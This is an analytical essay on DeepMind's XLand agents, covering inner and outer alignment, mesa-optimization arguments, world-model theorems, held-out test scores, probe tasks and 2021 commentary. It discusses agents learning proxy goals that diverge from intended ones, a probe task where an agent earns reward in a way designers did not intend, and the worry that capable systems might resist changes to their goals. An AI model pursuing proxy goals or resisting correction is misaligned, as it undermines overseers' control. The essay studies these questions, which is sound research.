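Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the outer alignment problem, the gap between the reward and what the programmers want, from the inner alignment problem, the gap between the reward and the goal a network has learned. Varied tasks can narrow the inner gap but not the outer one, because the reward for each new task is computed in the same way. To close the outer gap, designers would need tasks in which the description is wrong, and a reward from some other source, such as a human judge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their own remedy, training on tasks where the agent's regret is high, also depends on the reward. They assume that it reliably favours the intended goal in the levels where a proxy goal diverges from that goal.

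### Whether variety favours agents that search

Even if rewards leave the choice of goal open, varied tasks might still favour agents that pursue goals over agents that run on heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues give an argument for this, in which a system counts as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is also a search, and the effort can go into tuning heuristics in advance or into building a network that does its own searching when it meets a task.

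Their simple model measures this effort in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of remaining candidates. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of task that each need completely different behaviour. A network able to contribute $x$ bits of search in any task costs $f(x)$ to build. Training has to divide the remaining effort among all $N$ kinds, so each task benefits from

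$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. To see how this works, take $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x$, both made up for illustration. With 5 kinds of task, putting everything into heuristics gives each kind 200 bits, while putting everything into search gives each 100. With 100 kinds of task, heuristics get only 10 bits each, but search still provides 100. The more varied the environment, the more it pays to build a network that searches.

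The weak point in applying this to XLand is $N$. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the number is vague, because one can divide an environment into kinds of task at several levels. Many of XLand's games need the same skills, and a heuristic like "walk towards the named object" helps in many of them. If $N$ counts only games that need distinct behaviour, it could be small enough for heuristics to cover. In the discussion under *Proposal*, a reader asks how to define diversity, and suggests that data is more diverse the more separate subnetworks it takes to fit its different parts. By that standard, a huge number of games that the same few habits can handle would not be very diverse.

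Several features of XLand's agents also affect how much they would gain from learning to search. They must pick an action at every timestep with a fixed amount of computation, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to favour heuristics. Memory should help search, since it lets a network carry intermediate results from one timestep to the next. Hubinger and colleagues also expect less need for learned search where designers have built some in, and GOAT's comparison of options arguably does some of what search would do. Search is worthwhile only if the network can predict reasonably well what its options will lead to, which is hard in a physical world seen through small images.

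If training does produce a network that searches, the model doesn't cover what it will search for. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason why complex environments might favour proxy goals. Working out how each action affects the real goal takes computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. The more complex the environment, the more computation a proxy saves and the more proxies there are, as long as their connection to reward is fairly stable.

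XLand's varied goals break that connection for "hold the purple sphere" but leave it largely intact for "keep control of the named object". An agent with the second goal wouldn't need to work out each time why control is useful. This argument therefore gives some reason to expect varied training to produce goal-directed agents, but much less reason to expect those agents to have the intended goal.

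### What a capable agent has to encode

A more rigorous result comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025). *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. Researchers use the term "world model" for many things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means estimated probabilities $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$, each giving the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Unlike Genie, it need not produce pictures.

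The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state in full and chooses its actions deterministically. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, which excludes inescapable pits. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or several such sequences joined by OR. Each subgoal is something to achieve now, at the next step or eventually, and the goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The failure rate $\delta$ is thus a relative form of regret. Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy can recover estimates whose error satisfies

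$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a slab lands flat with probability 0.7 when the agent pushes it, and an experimenter wants to infer this probability from the agent's behaviour. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the slab land flat at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and then have it land flat more than $k$ times. A competent agent turns left if $k$ is 90 and right if $k$ is 50. It switches when $k$ is near 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability even though the agent never reports it.

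If an event has probability 0.7, an agent that never fails on goals up to depth 101 allows that probability to be estimated to within about 0.065. At depth 10,001, the error falls to about 0.0065. A failure rate of one half raises the error at depth 101 only to about 0.09, so an agent that can handle long sequences must encode a good model even if it often fails. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events: for a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore perform very well overall without learning about rare hazards.

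Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate in the formula, as goal depth $n$ increased.

XLand meets few of the theorem's conditions. Its goals concern only the current state, which gives them a depth of 1 in the theorem's terms, and at that depth the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent needs no world model if it only ever has to reach a goal state at the next step. XLand falls between that case and the one the theorem covers, because its agents usually need many steps to reach a rewarding state but don't have to follow a required sequence. The theorem also concerns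 new goals in one fixed environment, whereas XLand varies the worlds as well. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changes in the environment requires causal knowledge that adapting to new goals does not.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, provided their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents that see the full state, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

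In the extension to agents with a partial view, goals refer to the true state and have no deadline. After its first choice, an agent can therefore do as well as possible by moving at random, and it can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking longer might also make the result false. XLand has a discount and a limit of 900 timesteps, so this version does not apply to it directly either.

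The theorem and its extensions are about competence. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal. The experimenter supplies the goal, and the proof assumes that the agent is good at achieving it.

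The theorem also doesn't separate goal pursuit from heuristics. An enormous table of habits with a low enough failure rate would satisfy it as well as a planner would. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also point out that an accurate model can guide good behaviour for any well-defined objective, which would include a proxy goal.

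### The prior that training supplies

The agents in XLand have memory, so they can also learn during an episode. Training on many tasks can shape how a network learns from recent experience while its weights stay fixed, which is called memory-based meta-learning. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that such training pushes a network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, the best possible behaviour for an agent that starts with certain expectations and revises them correctly as evidence comes in.

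The reasoning is short. Suppose training draws each task $\theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$ and raises the average return over all of them. The agent doesn't know which task it is in and has only its history $h$ to go on. The action with the best average result after that history is the one with the highest expected return when each task has the weight

$$p(\theta \mid h) \propto p(h \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

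This is Bayes' rule, with the training distribution as the prior. Training favours networks that behave as though they calculate probabilities this way, whether or not they do.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on prediction problems and bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved much like the Bayes-optimal solutions, and the internal states of the two matched closely enough for each to simulate the other. These tasks were simple enough for the researchers to work out the optimal behaviour exactly, which nobody could do for XLand.

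If the result does extend to XLand, the habit of tagging other players becomes harder to interpret, because an agent pursuing the given goal could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose the goal is "be near the purple sphere" and another player is carrying the sphere. With made-up numbers, tagging that player and fetching the sphere earns 300 timesteps of reward on average, while waiting earns 400 if the player is bringing the sphere over and nothing otherwise. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the player is helping exceeds 75%. If just 5% of such players helped during training, an agent that pursues the given goal will tag on sight. In a new setting full of helpful players, it will wrongly keep tagging them until it has seen enough evidence to change its expectations.

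If the prior gives something a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. On this account, an agent that has met only harmless drops has no reason to hesitate at a pit that looks like one of them. A wrong prior can thus make an agent fail even if it has the intended goal. The theory also does not establish that the agent has that goal, because two goals that give equal reward throughout training have the same Bayes-optimal behaviour there.

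XLand's training distribution is not fixed either, because the filter described earlier removes some tasks. The prior therefore reflects the tasks that remain. When another player reliably brings the sphere to the agent, the random control policy also earns reward, and the filter drops the task. The agents therefore practise with fewer helpful players than XLand's generator provides, and a Bayes-optimal agent trained this way would expect too little help.

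## Scores on games the agents had never seen

Theory doesn't settle what XLand's agents learned to pursue, but it predicts that some kinds of agent would do badly on new tasks. Stooke and colleagues measured zero-shot performance on two sets of held-out tasks, a large one generated by a program and a small one they designed by hand.

### The two test sets

The generated test set contains 1,678 world-game pairs. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. The worlds come from the same evolutionary process that supplied the training worlds. The researchers sampled evenly across its history, from the simple early worlds to the complicated late ones, then mirrored some and moved objects around. They also added worlds with a central island or narrow, door-like passages, which had rarely appeared before.

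The researchers sampled equally from different levels of competitiveness to cover every kind of game. To measure a game's competitiveness, they took all the combinations of true and false predicates in which at least one player earns reward, and calculated the share in which another player earns nothing. If one player has to hold the yellow sphere and the other has to be near the yellow pyramid, three of the four combinations reward somebody and two of those three reward only one player, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. Hide and seek has a competitiveness of 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal has a competitiveness of 0. The researchers also sampled evenly across the number of options and predicates, so the sample has plenty of simple goals as well as complicated ones. They removed goals that are always or never true.

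One of the co-players does nothing and another acts at random. The rest are agents the team trained earlier in the project on simpler versions of the tasks, such as games with a single predicate. The agents under test had never played with these earlier agents.

The program rejected any training task the generator proposed if its world or game matched one in the test set. Games that differed only in colour counted as matches, so if a test game involved a purple sphere, the same game with a yellow sphere was also excluded from training. Population-based training used a separate validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs, not the test set, to decide which agents to copy.

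These rules still allow an agent to practise the exact instruction it later receives in a test, because a game consists of all the players' goals and an agent sees only its own. Stooke and colleagues point out that hide and seek never occurs in training. But agents do train on the goal "see the opponent" while the opponent is trying to do something else, so the new element for a seeker is an opponent that hides.

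The 42 hand-authored tasks include versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, and physical puzzles such as crossing a gap. The generator would produce many of these tasks very rarely or never, and the researchers kept all 42 out of training.

### Comparing scores across games

A return of 300 could be excellent in one game and poor in another, so an average of raw returns would mostly reflect the games in which reward is plentiful. Stooke and colleagues instead compare each agent with a set of reference agents. For agent $\pi$ and goal $g$, the normalised score is

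$$\frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)}.$$

Here $\text{perf}(\pi, g)$ is the agent's average return over worlds when it faces the co-players and co-player goals that lower its return the most. The maximum in the denominator is over mixtures of the reference agents, where a mixture picks one of them at random for each episode.

Suppose an agent's return is 600 in a game where the best mixture gets 800, and 60 in a harder game where the best mixture gets 40. Its normalised scores are 75% and 150%. The agent scores higher in the harder game, even though it spends only a fifteenth of that episode in a rewarding state and a perfect player might have got a return of 500.

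The researchers then sort the scores. Suppose an agent plays eleven games and gets 0, 40, 75, 90, 95, 105, 110, 120, 130, 150 and 200%. It earned some reward in ten of the eleven, so its participation is 91%. The median is the middle score, 105%, and the 10th percentile is the second lowest, 40%. The average is 101%, which doesn't show that the agent failed one game and did badly in another. Doubling the top score to 400% would raise the average to about 120% but leave the other three figures unchanged.

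The median can exceed 100% because the reference agents for the test set are its seven fixed co-players. The agents being tested are not among them, so they can do better than all seven.

### The results

Final test scores were much higher than those from the second generation, the last to train with self reward-play.

| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent of generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
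| Best agent of generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

DeepMind's announcement gives the final participation as 94% and the final median as 110%. On the hand-authored tasks, the final agent's average return was 585 out of 900. It earned some reward on 36 of the 42 tasks, including one that only requires it to stay where it starts.

The second-generation agents are a useful comparison because self reward-play had trained them to keep switching their goals on and off. Yet the best of them earned some reward on 91% of the tasks, only four percentage points less than the final agent. Such an agent can easily manage this, because participation requires only one rewarded timestep out of 900, or about an eighth of a second. The same agent's median score was still 79%. The 10th percentile separates the two agents far better, but the final agent had also trained for much longer and against stronger co-players,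 so its goal may not account for the whole difference.

Participation is easy in some tasks. Under the test set's rules, a goal such as "do not hold the purple sphere" counts as non-trivial because it is sometimes false. An agent that walks to the sphere, picks it up and never lets go still participates, because it earns reward until it picks the sphere up.

The final agent earned reward on all but about 5% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the failures and concluded that even a human could not have solved these tasks. Most of them required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one other task, a rare physics bug had put the necessary object out of reach.

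That result depends on the researchers' judgement of which tasks are impossible, which they made after seeing where the agents failed. They give no scores for human players. One of the hand-authored tasks also casts some doubt on the explanation. It asks the agent to get another player onto a particular floor. That player follows the agent, so the agent only has to lead it there, but it never succeeded. The agent would probably have failed some of the "impossible" test tasks even if the co-players had cooperated.

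The normalised scores also need care because the reference agents are a modest standard, most of them having trained on simpler tasks than those in the test. Stooke and colleagues found that the final agent's normalised scores were highest in some of the most demanding games, including highly competitive games, games with many predicates, and games in which the agent must change several things before it earns any reward. Agents with simpler training would also struggle most in these games, so the researchers describe the pattern as improvement relative to the reference agents. It does not mean that the final agent came closest to perfect play in the hardest games.

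Comparing an agent with other trained agents can also hide a habit they all share. Suppose the best possible return in some game is 400, and an agent that tags every player carrying the object it needs gets only 300. If the best reference agent has the same habit and also gets 300, the normalised score is 100%. Regret would include the 100 timesteps of missed reward, but calculating it requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows for most XLand tasks.

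### Fine-tuning on single tasks

A further experiment gives a rough idea of how much reward the agent was missing. Stooke and colleagues selected some of the hand-authored tasks and trained the finished agent on each one for another 100 million steps, which took about half an hour. They did this without the task filter or population-based training. For comparison, they trained a new agent from scratch for the same number of steps.

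The researchers used 900 as an upper bound on perfect play, since no return can exceed it. The bound is loose, because even a perfect player needs time to get to the objects. The new agents reached 9% of the bound on average and earned nothing on most of the tasks. The finished agent reached 39% zero-shot and 77% after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned agent reached 77% of the bound on these tasks, so the zero-shot agent got at most about half of the achievable return, and its average regret was at least 340 timesteps per episode. The selected tasks must have been harder for it than the full hand-authored set, where its average return was 65% of the same bound. Still, the result shows that the zero-shot agent had substantial room to improve on these tasks, even though a median of 112% could suggest that there was little left to gain.

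The low scores of the new agents show that the finished agent had learned a great deal from its earlier training that it could reuse. Fine-tuning added only 100 million steps, about 0.05% of the more than 200 billion it had already taken. In the task with the follower, this was enough for the agent to lead the other player to the right floor consistently. It could presumably already walk there but lacked the tactic of leading the other player.

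None of this reveals much about the agent's goals. Navigating and handling objects are useful skills whatever an agent is trying to achieve, and even if it only runs on habits. Fine-tuning also removes the main reason to follow instructions, because the goal description never changes while an agent trains on a single task. A fixed routine that ignores the description can then earn as much reward as following it.

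### What high scores say about goals

Kirk and colleagues explain that zero-shot generalisation is of interest because agents in the real world will face diverse, changing and hard-to-predict conditions. XLand's generated test set is much closer to the training tasks. Its worlds and games are new, and so are most of its co-players, but they come from nearly the same generator, so they can't expose a habit that relies on one of the generator's regularities. The hand-authored tasks avoid this problem to some extent, but a task's overall score gives little indication of why the agent did well or badly.

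The agents' scores across such varied goals are strong evidence that they use their goal descriptions. An agent that always sought the same object would fail most games, and no policy that ignored its goal description could plausibly reach 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten.

The scores are also evidence against some proxy goals that do depend on the description, such as controlling whichever object the description names. If the goal is to have the black pyramid on the orange floor, an agent that keeps the pyramid in the air earns nothing. The game generator also uses negated predicates freely, such as the pyramid not being near the yellow sphere, so an agent that overlooked the "not" would fail often.

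With the goal "do not hold the purple sphere", the co-player that does nothing would usually earn the full reward of 900, so the reference score is the maximum. An agent that picked up the sphere after 90 timesteps and kept it would score 10%. If more than a tenth of the test games were like this, its 10th percentile score would fall to that level. The final agent scored below 82% in at most about a tenth of the games, and it earned nothing in roughly half of those. So it earned some reward but scored below 82% of the reference in only about one game in twenty. A proxy goal that reduced its reward by more than 18% would have to do so in a small minority of games, or in games where the reference agents also did badly.

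This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour depends on the details of their instructions, but habits can depend on those details too. An agent might have one habit of picking up any object that the description says to hold, another of carrying an object to the named floor and letting go of it when the description contains "on", and a third of moving two objects apart when it contains "not near". XLand's goals use so few relations that a fairly small collection of such habits could cover a huge number of goals. DeepMind also reports that the agents often keep changing things around them until they reach a rewarding state. An agent that does this and stops when it recognises success could earn reward in many games without planning how to reach the goal.

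The test set may contain some situations in which such habits stop serving the goal, for example because another player is already helping. Even then, the habits affect the score only through the timesteps of reward the agent loses. An agent that interferes out of habit can lose as many timesteps of reward as one that misjudges what the other player is doing.

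## Probe tasks and changes of goal during play

A tester can tell a habit from a goal only by watching what an agent does when the two call for different behaviour. Stooke and colleagues came closest to this with probe tasks, which they designed by hand to see how their agents would handle a particular situation. They also changed the agents' goals during play.

### Changing the goal

Stooke and colleagues tested how the agents would handle a change of goal within an episode, which never occurred in training. They used 500 tasks from the test set, all with goals made up of a single predicate, such as being near a yellow cube, and lengthened each episode by half, to 1,350 timesteps. The agent played with one goal for the first 450 timesteps, and its score did not count. The researchers then gave it a different goal and measured its performance over the remaining 900. The other players did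 nothing throughout.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same games but erased the agent's memory when the goal changed, so that it started on the new goal as though an episode had just begun. The agent scored almost the same with and without the erasure.

This is strong evidence that the agent doesn't settle on a goal at the start of an episode and stick to it. It also counts against one habit from the purple-sphere example, staying put after finding a rewarding state. If the agent had remembered its success and stayed where it was, it would have done worse than an agent with no memory of it. But the comparison can't detect habits that depend on what the agent currently sees or carries. Erasing an agent's memory doesn't make it drop the sphere it is holding, so a habit of holding on to objects would lower both scores.

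It is a little odd that the scores were so close. After a minute in the arena, an agent with its memory intact should have some idea of where things are and so reach the next target sooner. Perhaps the tasks were so easy that this knowledge saved little time. The knowledge may also have offset a small loss in score from changing goals, in which case the old goal did have some lingering effect.

The network's design makes the result less surprising, since its memory never receives the goal. The goals were also the simplest XLand allows. The agent never had to choose between options or satisfy two predicates at once, and nobody was trying to stop it. An agent that seeks control, or one that acts on habits triggered by the goal's description, would usually pass such a test too.

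A direct reversal, such as from "hold the purple sphere" to "do not hold the purple sphere", would be more revealing but was probably rare. If the researchers drew both goals uniformly at random from the 212 predicates and their negations, the chance of an exact reversal was 1 in 423, so the 500 tasks would include about one reversal. An agent could fail every reversal with almost no effect on its average score.

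The test also does not show whether an agent would try to prevent a change to its goal, a common worry about more capable systems. The agents in the arena had no warning of the change and no control over it.

### Finding a solution by accident

In one probe task, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor, but no ramp leads up to it, which never happens in the generated worlds. The agent first moved around the raised block, apparently looking for a ramp, and then began throwing objects about. Around five seconds into the episode, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent kept the slab in place with its freeze gadget and soon climbed up to the pyramid.

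Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been throwing objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or because it has a general habit of moving objects around when it doesn't know what to do. On either explanation, it did not throw the slab to build a ramp.

The freezing is harder to dismiss, because the agent froze the right object at the right moment. An agent that was trying to reach the pyramid and saw that the slab now led there would do this, but so would an agent that habitually freezes any object that lands at a convenient angle. A tester could move the pyramid to the lower floor and see whether the agent still freezes slabs that land against the raised block.

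DeepMind also published recordings of the same agents using objects to reach the pyramid in several different ways. Agents repeating a memorised sequence of movements would not reach it in different ways. But a few recordings of successes don't show how often the agents fail, and random throwing would also produce a different solution each time.

Another probe task put the agent in a big open room with three cubes and the goal

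$$\begin{aligned}&\text{near(black cube, purple cube) AND near(yellow cube, purple cube)}\\&\text{AND not near(black cube, yellow cube).}\end{aligned}$$

The solution is to place the cubes roughly in a line, with the purple one in the middle. The three predicates have eight possible combinations of true and false, and only one earns reward. Far fewer than one in eight arrangements of the cubes in the room produce that combination, because the black and yellow cubes must each be within a metre of the purple one and more than a metre from each other.

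The agent started by bringing the cubes together. At about ten seconds, the yellow and black cubes were too close to each other. The agent looked at the cubes and began moving them again. It kept rearranging and checking them until, at about fifty seconds, it found by chance an arrangement that satisfied the goal. It looked at the cubes once more and then left them where they were.

The agent stopped, which is the best evidence in this task that it was pursuing a goal. It had no score to watch, and a simple habit of shuffling objects would have continued. Its search was inefficient, since an agent that understood what was wrong at ten seconds could have carried the yellow cube round to the far side of the purple one. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent experiments as a general fallback when it can't work out what to do.

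When an agent falls back on experimenting, the description determines when it stops and perhaps which objects it moves, but barely affects how it moves them. Experimenting can look like pursuing a goal when random changes soon lead to a rewarding state and the agent can undo its mistakes.

### Where trial and error fails

Trial and error works badly in several of the six hand-authored tasks on which the agents earned nothing. In one, the agent has to build a ramp to reach an object on the other side of a chasm. Instead it falls in and is stuck there for the rest of the episode, so it can't try another approach. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents, which met no such traps in training, assume they cannot get trapped. The agent did earn some reward in a version with a smaller gap.

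The agents also failed at tasks that require several ramps to get up several floors. This failure is more informative, because an agent that understood how the slab had helped it reach the pyramid could use the same method on the next floor, while one that relied on lucky throws would need to be lucky every time. As a made-up example, if throwing objects around for a minute produces a usable ramp one time in five, it will produce ramps in two successive minutes only one time in 25. The failures suggest that the agents had not learned a general method of building ramps. Another possible reason is that the heavy discount on later rewards gave them little incentive to learn plans with several stages.

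In another task, the agent could see the cube it had to reach but had no direct path to it, and it never reached the cube. But it earned reward in a similar task where the target was a floor, so a habit of heading straight for a visible target probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

The other three failed tasks require the agent to influence another player. Two are versions of the task in which it has to lead a follower to a particular floor. In the third, it has to make another player stand near certain objects. The agent can't see the other player's goal, so it would have to try different movements and watch how that player responds. Stooke and colleagues found that it doesn't do this, even though it experiments freely with objects.

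The choice of training tasks may explain the difference. Goals of this kind are often impossible, and the task filter drops impossible tasks, so the agents probably had little practice at influencing others, though they had plenty of practice at moving objects.

### A possible trace of early training

The habit of throwing objects around might come from self reward-play, which rewarded the first two generations of agents for repeatedly achieving and then undoing their goals. This is an inference from how Stooke and colleagues trained the agents, and they did not test it.

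The third generation imitated an agent trained in this way whenever it was not being rewarded, and the final agents throw objects about under the same condition. Later training would not necessarily have removed this behaviour, because an agent that is receiving no reward loses nothing immediately by disturbing objects, and doing so sometimes leads to success.

But for the same reason, the ordinary reward could have taught the agents to disturb objects even without self reward-play. The published comparisons can't separate these explanations, because all the agents in the test of later-generation training began by imitating a teacher trained with self reward-play. A better test would be to train several generations without self reward-play and count how many objects the agents throw in an arena where the task is impossible. These agents would probably need more training to become equally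 skilled, since self reward-play greatly helped the early generations.

A probe task called Stop Rolling gives a faint hint of the same habit. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is not touching the bottom floor and the agent is not holding it. The final agent of the fourth generation lifts the sphere and drops it, earning reward briefly while it falls. The fifth-generation agent throws the sphere up the slope and blocks its way down. It often traps the sphere between its body and the wall, then stands still and earns reward for the rest of the episode.

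The fourth-generation agent's lifting and dropping resembles the switching that self reward-play had rewarded. But it also earns ordinary reward, so an agent with a different training history might discover the same trick. The trick satisfies the formula in a way the designers probably did not have in mind when they named the task. The fifth-generation agent behaves more as the designers would have expected, but this behavior also earns more reward. Its improvement therefore does not show whether it has a better grasp of the intended goal or just a more effective technique.

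### Other players

The agents tend to tag anyone who holds an object they need, whatever that player intends. Something similar happens in a probe task based on XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors, in which players hold coloured spheres. Purple beats yellow, yellow beats black and black beats purple. In the probe task, the other player only ever tries to hold the yellow sphere.

The fourth-generation agent tends to pick a sphere at random and earns nothing if it picks the black one while the other player has the yellow. The fifth-generation agent steals the yellow sphere and keeps it while the other player tries to get it back. It could have earned the same reward by picking up the purple sphere, which the other player doesn't want. Neither agent deliberately looked for the purple sphere. The fifth-generation agent can't see the other player's goal, but it could work out that purple would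 win from seeing that player with the yellow sphere. The theft suggests a habit of taking relevant objects from others, even when an easier option is available.

Hide and seek provides evidence on the other side. As a seeker, the fifth-generation agent follows the other player closely and rarely loses sight of it. This could result from the agents' general habit of seeking out other players. But as a hider, the same agent moves away from the other player, often up a ramp and onto the opposite side of a platform, so that the seeker has to go around. That habit can't explain both behaviours, so the agent's goal description must influence whether it approaches or retreats.

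The fourth-generation agent played both roles worse. As a hider, it moved somewhat randomly, with abrupt turns. As a seeker, it stood still once it saw the other player and did not anticipate that the player might move out of view.

To see how these skills developed, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent's network during training, one every 10 billion steps. They had every copy play every other copy and itself, running each of the 169 pairings in 1,000 worlds. The later copies were generally better at both hiding and seeking. The copies had never trained against each other or at hide and seek, so the agent must have learned these skills in other games.

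The researchers used the same 13 copies to study how the agents deal with conflict. In one game, a player earns reward for putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other earns it for putting the yellow sphere on a grey floor, so choosing the purple sphere avoids conflict. Both spheres are equally far away, and the players can see all the target floors from the start. When playing against copies of themselves, more trained agents chose the purple sphere more often, even though this did not necessarily increase their return on average. The early copies did not avoid conflict, and they earned less the more trained their opponents were.

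If avoiding conflict brings no extra reward in this game, the agent's preference for it must have another source. The agent may have learned in other games that competing for an object usually reduces its reward. Avoiding conflict could then be a habit, or it could reflect a sensible expectation in an agent that pursues its given goal. But the researchers ran the experiment in only one world, so a growing preference for the purple sphere or its location could produce a similar pattern. Repeating the experiment with the purple sphere as the contested object would test this.

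They also built a version of Chicken, a standard dilemma in game theory. Each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but if both stand firm, they get the worst outcome. In the researchers' payoff table, the players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both try to dominate. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 2 and the other gets 1.

XLand can't give a reward of 2 at a single timestep, so the researchers represented the payoffs by the number of options available. Each player has one cooperative option, which requires the other player to see a yellow pyramid, and two dominating options, which require the player to see the pyramid while the other player does not. All three options also specify how certain objects should be arranged. The players can't both satisfy a dominating option at the same time. A player that dominates gains an extra way to earn the usual reward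 but doesn't earn twice as much, so cooperating is less of a sacrifice than in ordinary Chicken.

As training progressed, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate versions of themselves from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may require both players to be capable of it. Agents could cooperate without caring about each other, because cooperation could be a more reliable way for an agent to reach its own goal when its opponent is strong enough to resist.

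### How people interpreted the agents in 2021

DeepMind described the agents' behaviours as "general" and "heuristic", in contrast to behaviours highly optimised for individual tasks. The agents experiment, build ramps, and use objects to block another player's view and to retrieve other objects. DeepMind's description fits the agents' behaviour in the probe tasks well, but it doesn't show whether they also pursue goals.

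Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, was more impressed when he shared the announcement on LessWrong. He called the agents a proof of concept for goal-directed artificial general intelligence and compared them to GPT-1, OpenAI's small first GPT language model. He expected two more papers and far more computing power to produce the equivalent of GPT-3, a much larger and more capable successor. Kokotajlo counts a system as an agent if it behaves in a goal-directed way, so his view did not depend on what was happening inside the network. He conceded that the agents seemed to follow fairly simple strategies, but thought the strategies looked human-like and would improve smoothly with larger networks and longer training on more varied environments.

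One commenter objected that the physics was always the same and the language for goals was narrow. On some tasks, the agent also seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until something worked. The commenter thought recognising success was easier than planning, because the simulator's own code already does it. The commenter acknowledged that recognising success takes the agent some skill, since it has to judge from small images what the simulator can read directly. But the objection fits the three-cube task well, where the agent recognised the solution much more easily than it found one.

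Another commenter replied that even this kind of experimentation is hard to learn, because an agent has to apply it to the right objects, use it only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as it succeeds. The commenter thought training had given the agents "a toolbox of strategies" and expected them to do well in other physical environments after some fine-tuning. On this view, an agent could have flexible habits without a plan for each task, and would use its goal description to help it choose a strategy and recognise when it had finished.

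*Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, contains a summary of the research and a more sceptical opinion by Rohin Shah. The summary says that the agents can experiment and robustly evaluate their options, but that they rarely extend their use of ramps to new situations and don't experiment with other players. In one of its examples, an agent changed its plan for a pyramid when it saw an easier way to earn reward. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* considers this change much less impressive, because the designers had built the comparison of options into the network.

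Shah thought the agents had learned strategies for a specific class of games, not general strategies for solving problems. He predicted that, even with a little fine-tuning, they would not work outside XLand unless the new environment looked very similar. The fine-tuning experiments took place within XLand, so they do not settle his disagreement with the commenter who expected wider transfer.

He reasoned that an agent can handle new values of a feature only if that feature varied during training. If an agent only has to reach yellow pyramids, it may learn a skill that works only for yellow ones, whereas training with many colours would force it to learn something more general. As a contrast, he pointed to an earlier hide-and-seek project by OpenAI. Its agents always had the same objective, developed fewer than ten strategies and could not adapt quickly to new tasks through fine-tuning.

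The chasm result fits Shah's rule, since every drop in training had a way out. The goal-swap result fits less well. Goals never changed within a training episode, but the agents coped with a change almost perfectly, perhaps because of the network's design. Shah described the rule as an approximation.

One reader of *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, who had worked on reinforcement learning in simpler randomised environments, doubted that anyone could express human values in XLand's goal syntax, which cannot express even "get the sphere without tagging anyone on the way". The reader would have been less pessimistic if the goals had been written in ordinary language and the goal network had included a pretrained language model.

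A commenter on LessWrong thought the agents seemed to treat their instructions merely as information about how to earn reward, and concluded that the approach would not produce corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction. The commenter suggested adding assistants to XLand to help another player. The assistants would receive that player's goal description but would have to infer its true reward from its behaviour. The existing agents failed to learn about another player's aims in this way, even when a player was following them around.

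## What the agents' networks represent

An agent that rearranges cubes until they satisfy its goal and then stops must somehow register that it has succeeded, but its behaviour shows little about how it does so. Stooke and colleagues therefore recorded the activity inside their final agent's network and checked which facts about the game they could read from it.

### Mapping the activations

At each timestep, a network module's state is a list of hundreds of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded the states of three modules: the recurrent network that serves as memory, the module that encodes the goal, and the goal-attention module, whose output feeds the choice of action. The recordings came from 30,000 episodes on test tasks according to the main text, but from 3,000 according to the appendix, with 60 timesteps sampled from each for a total of 180,000 states.

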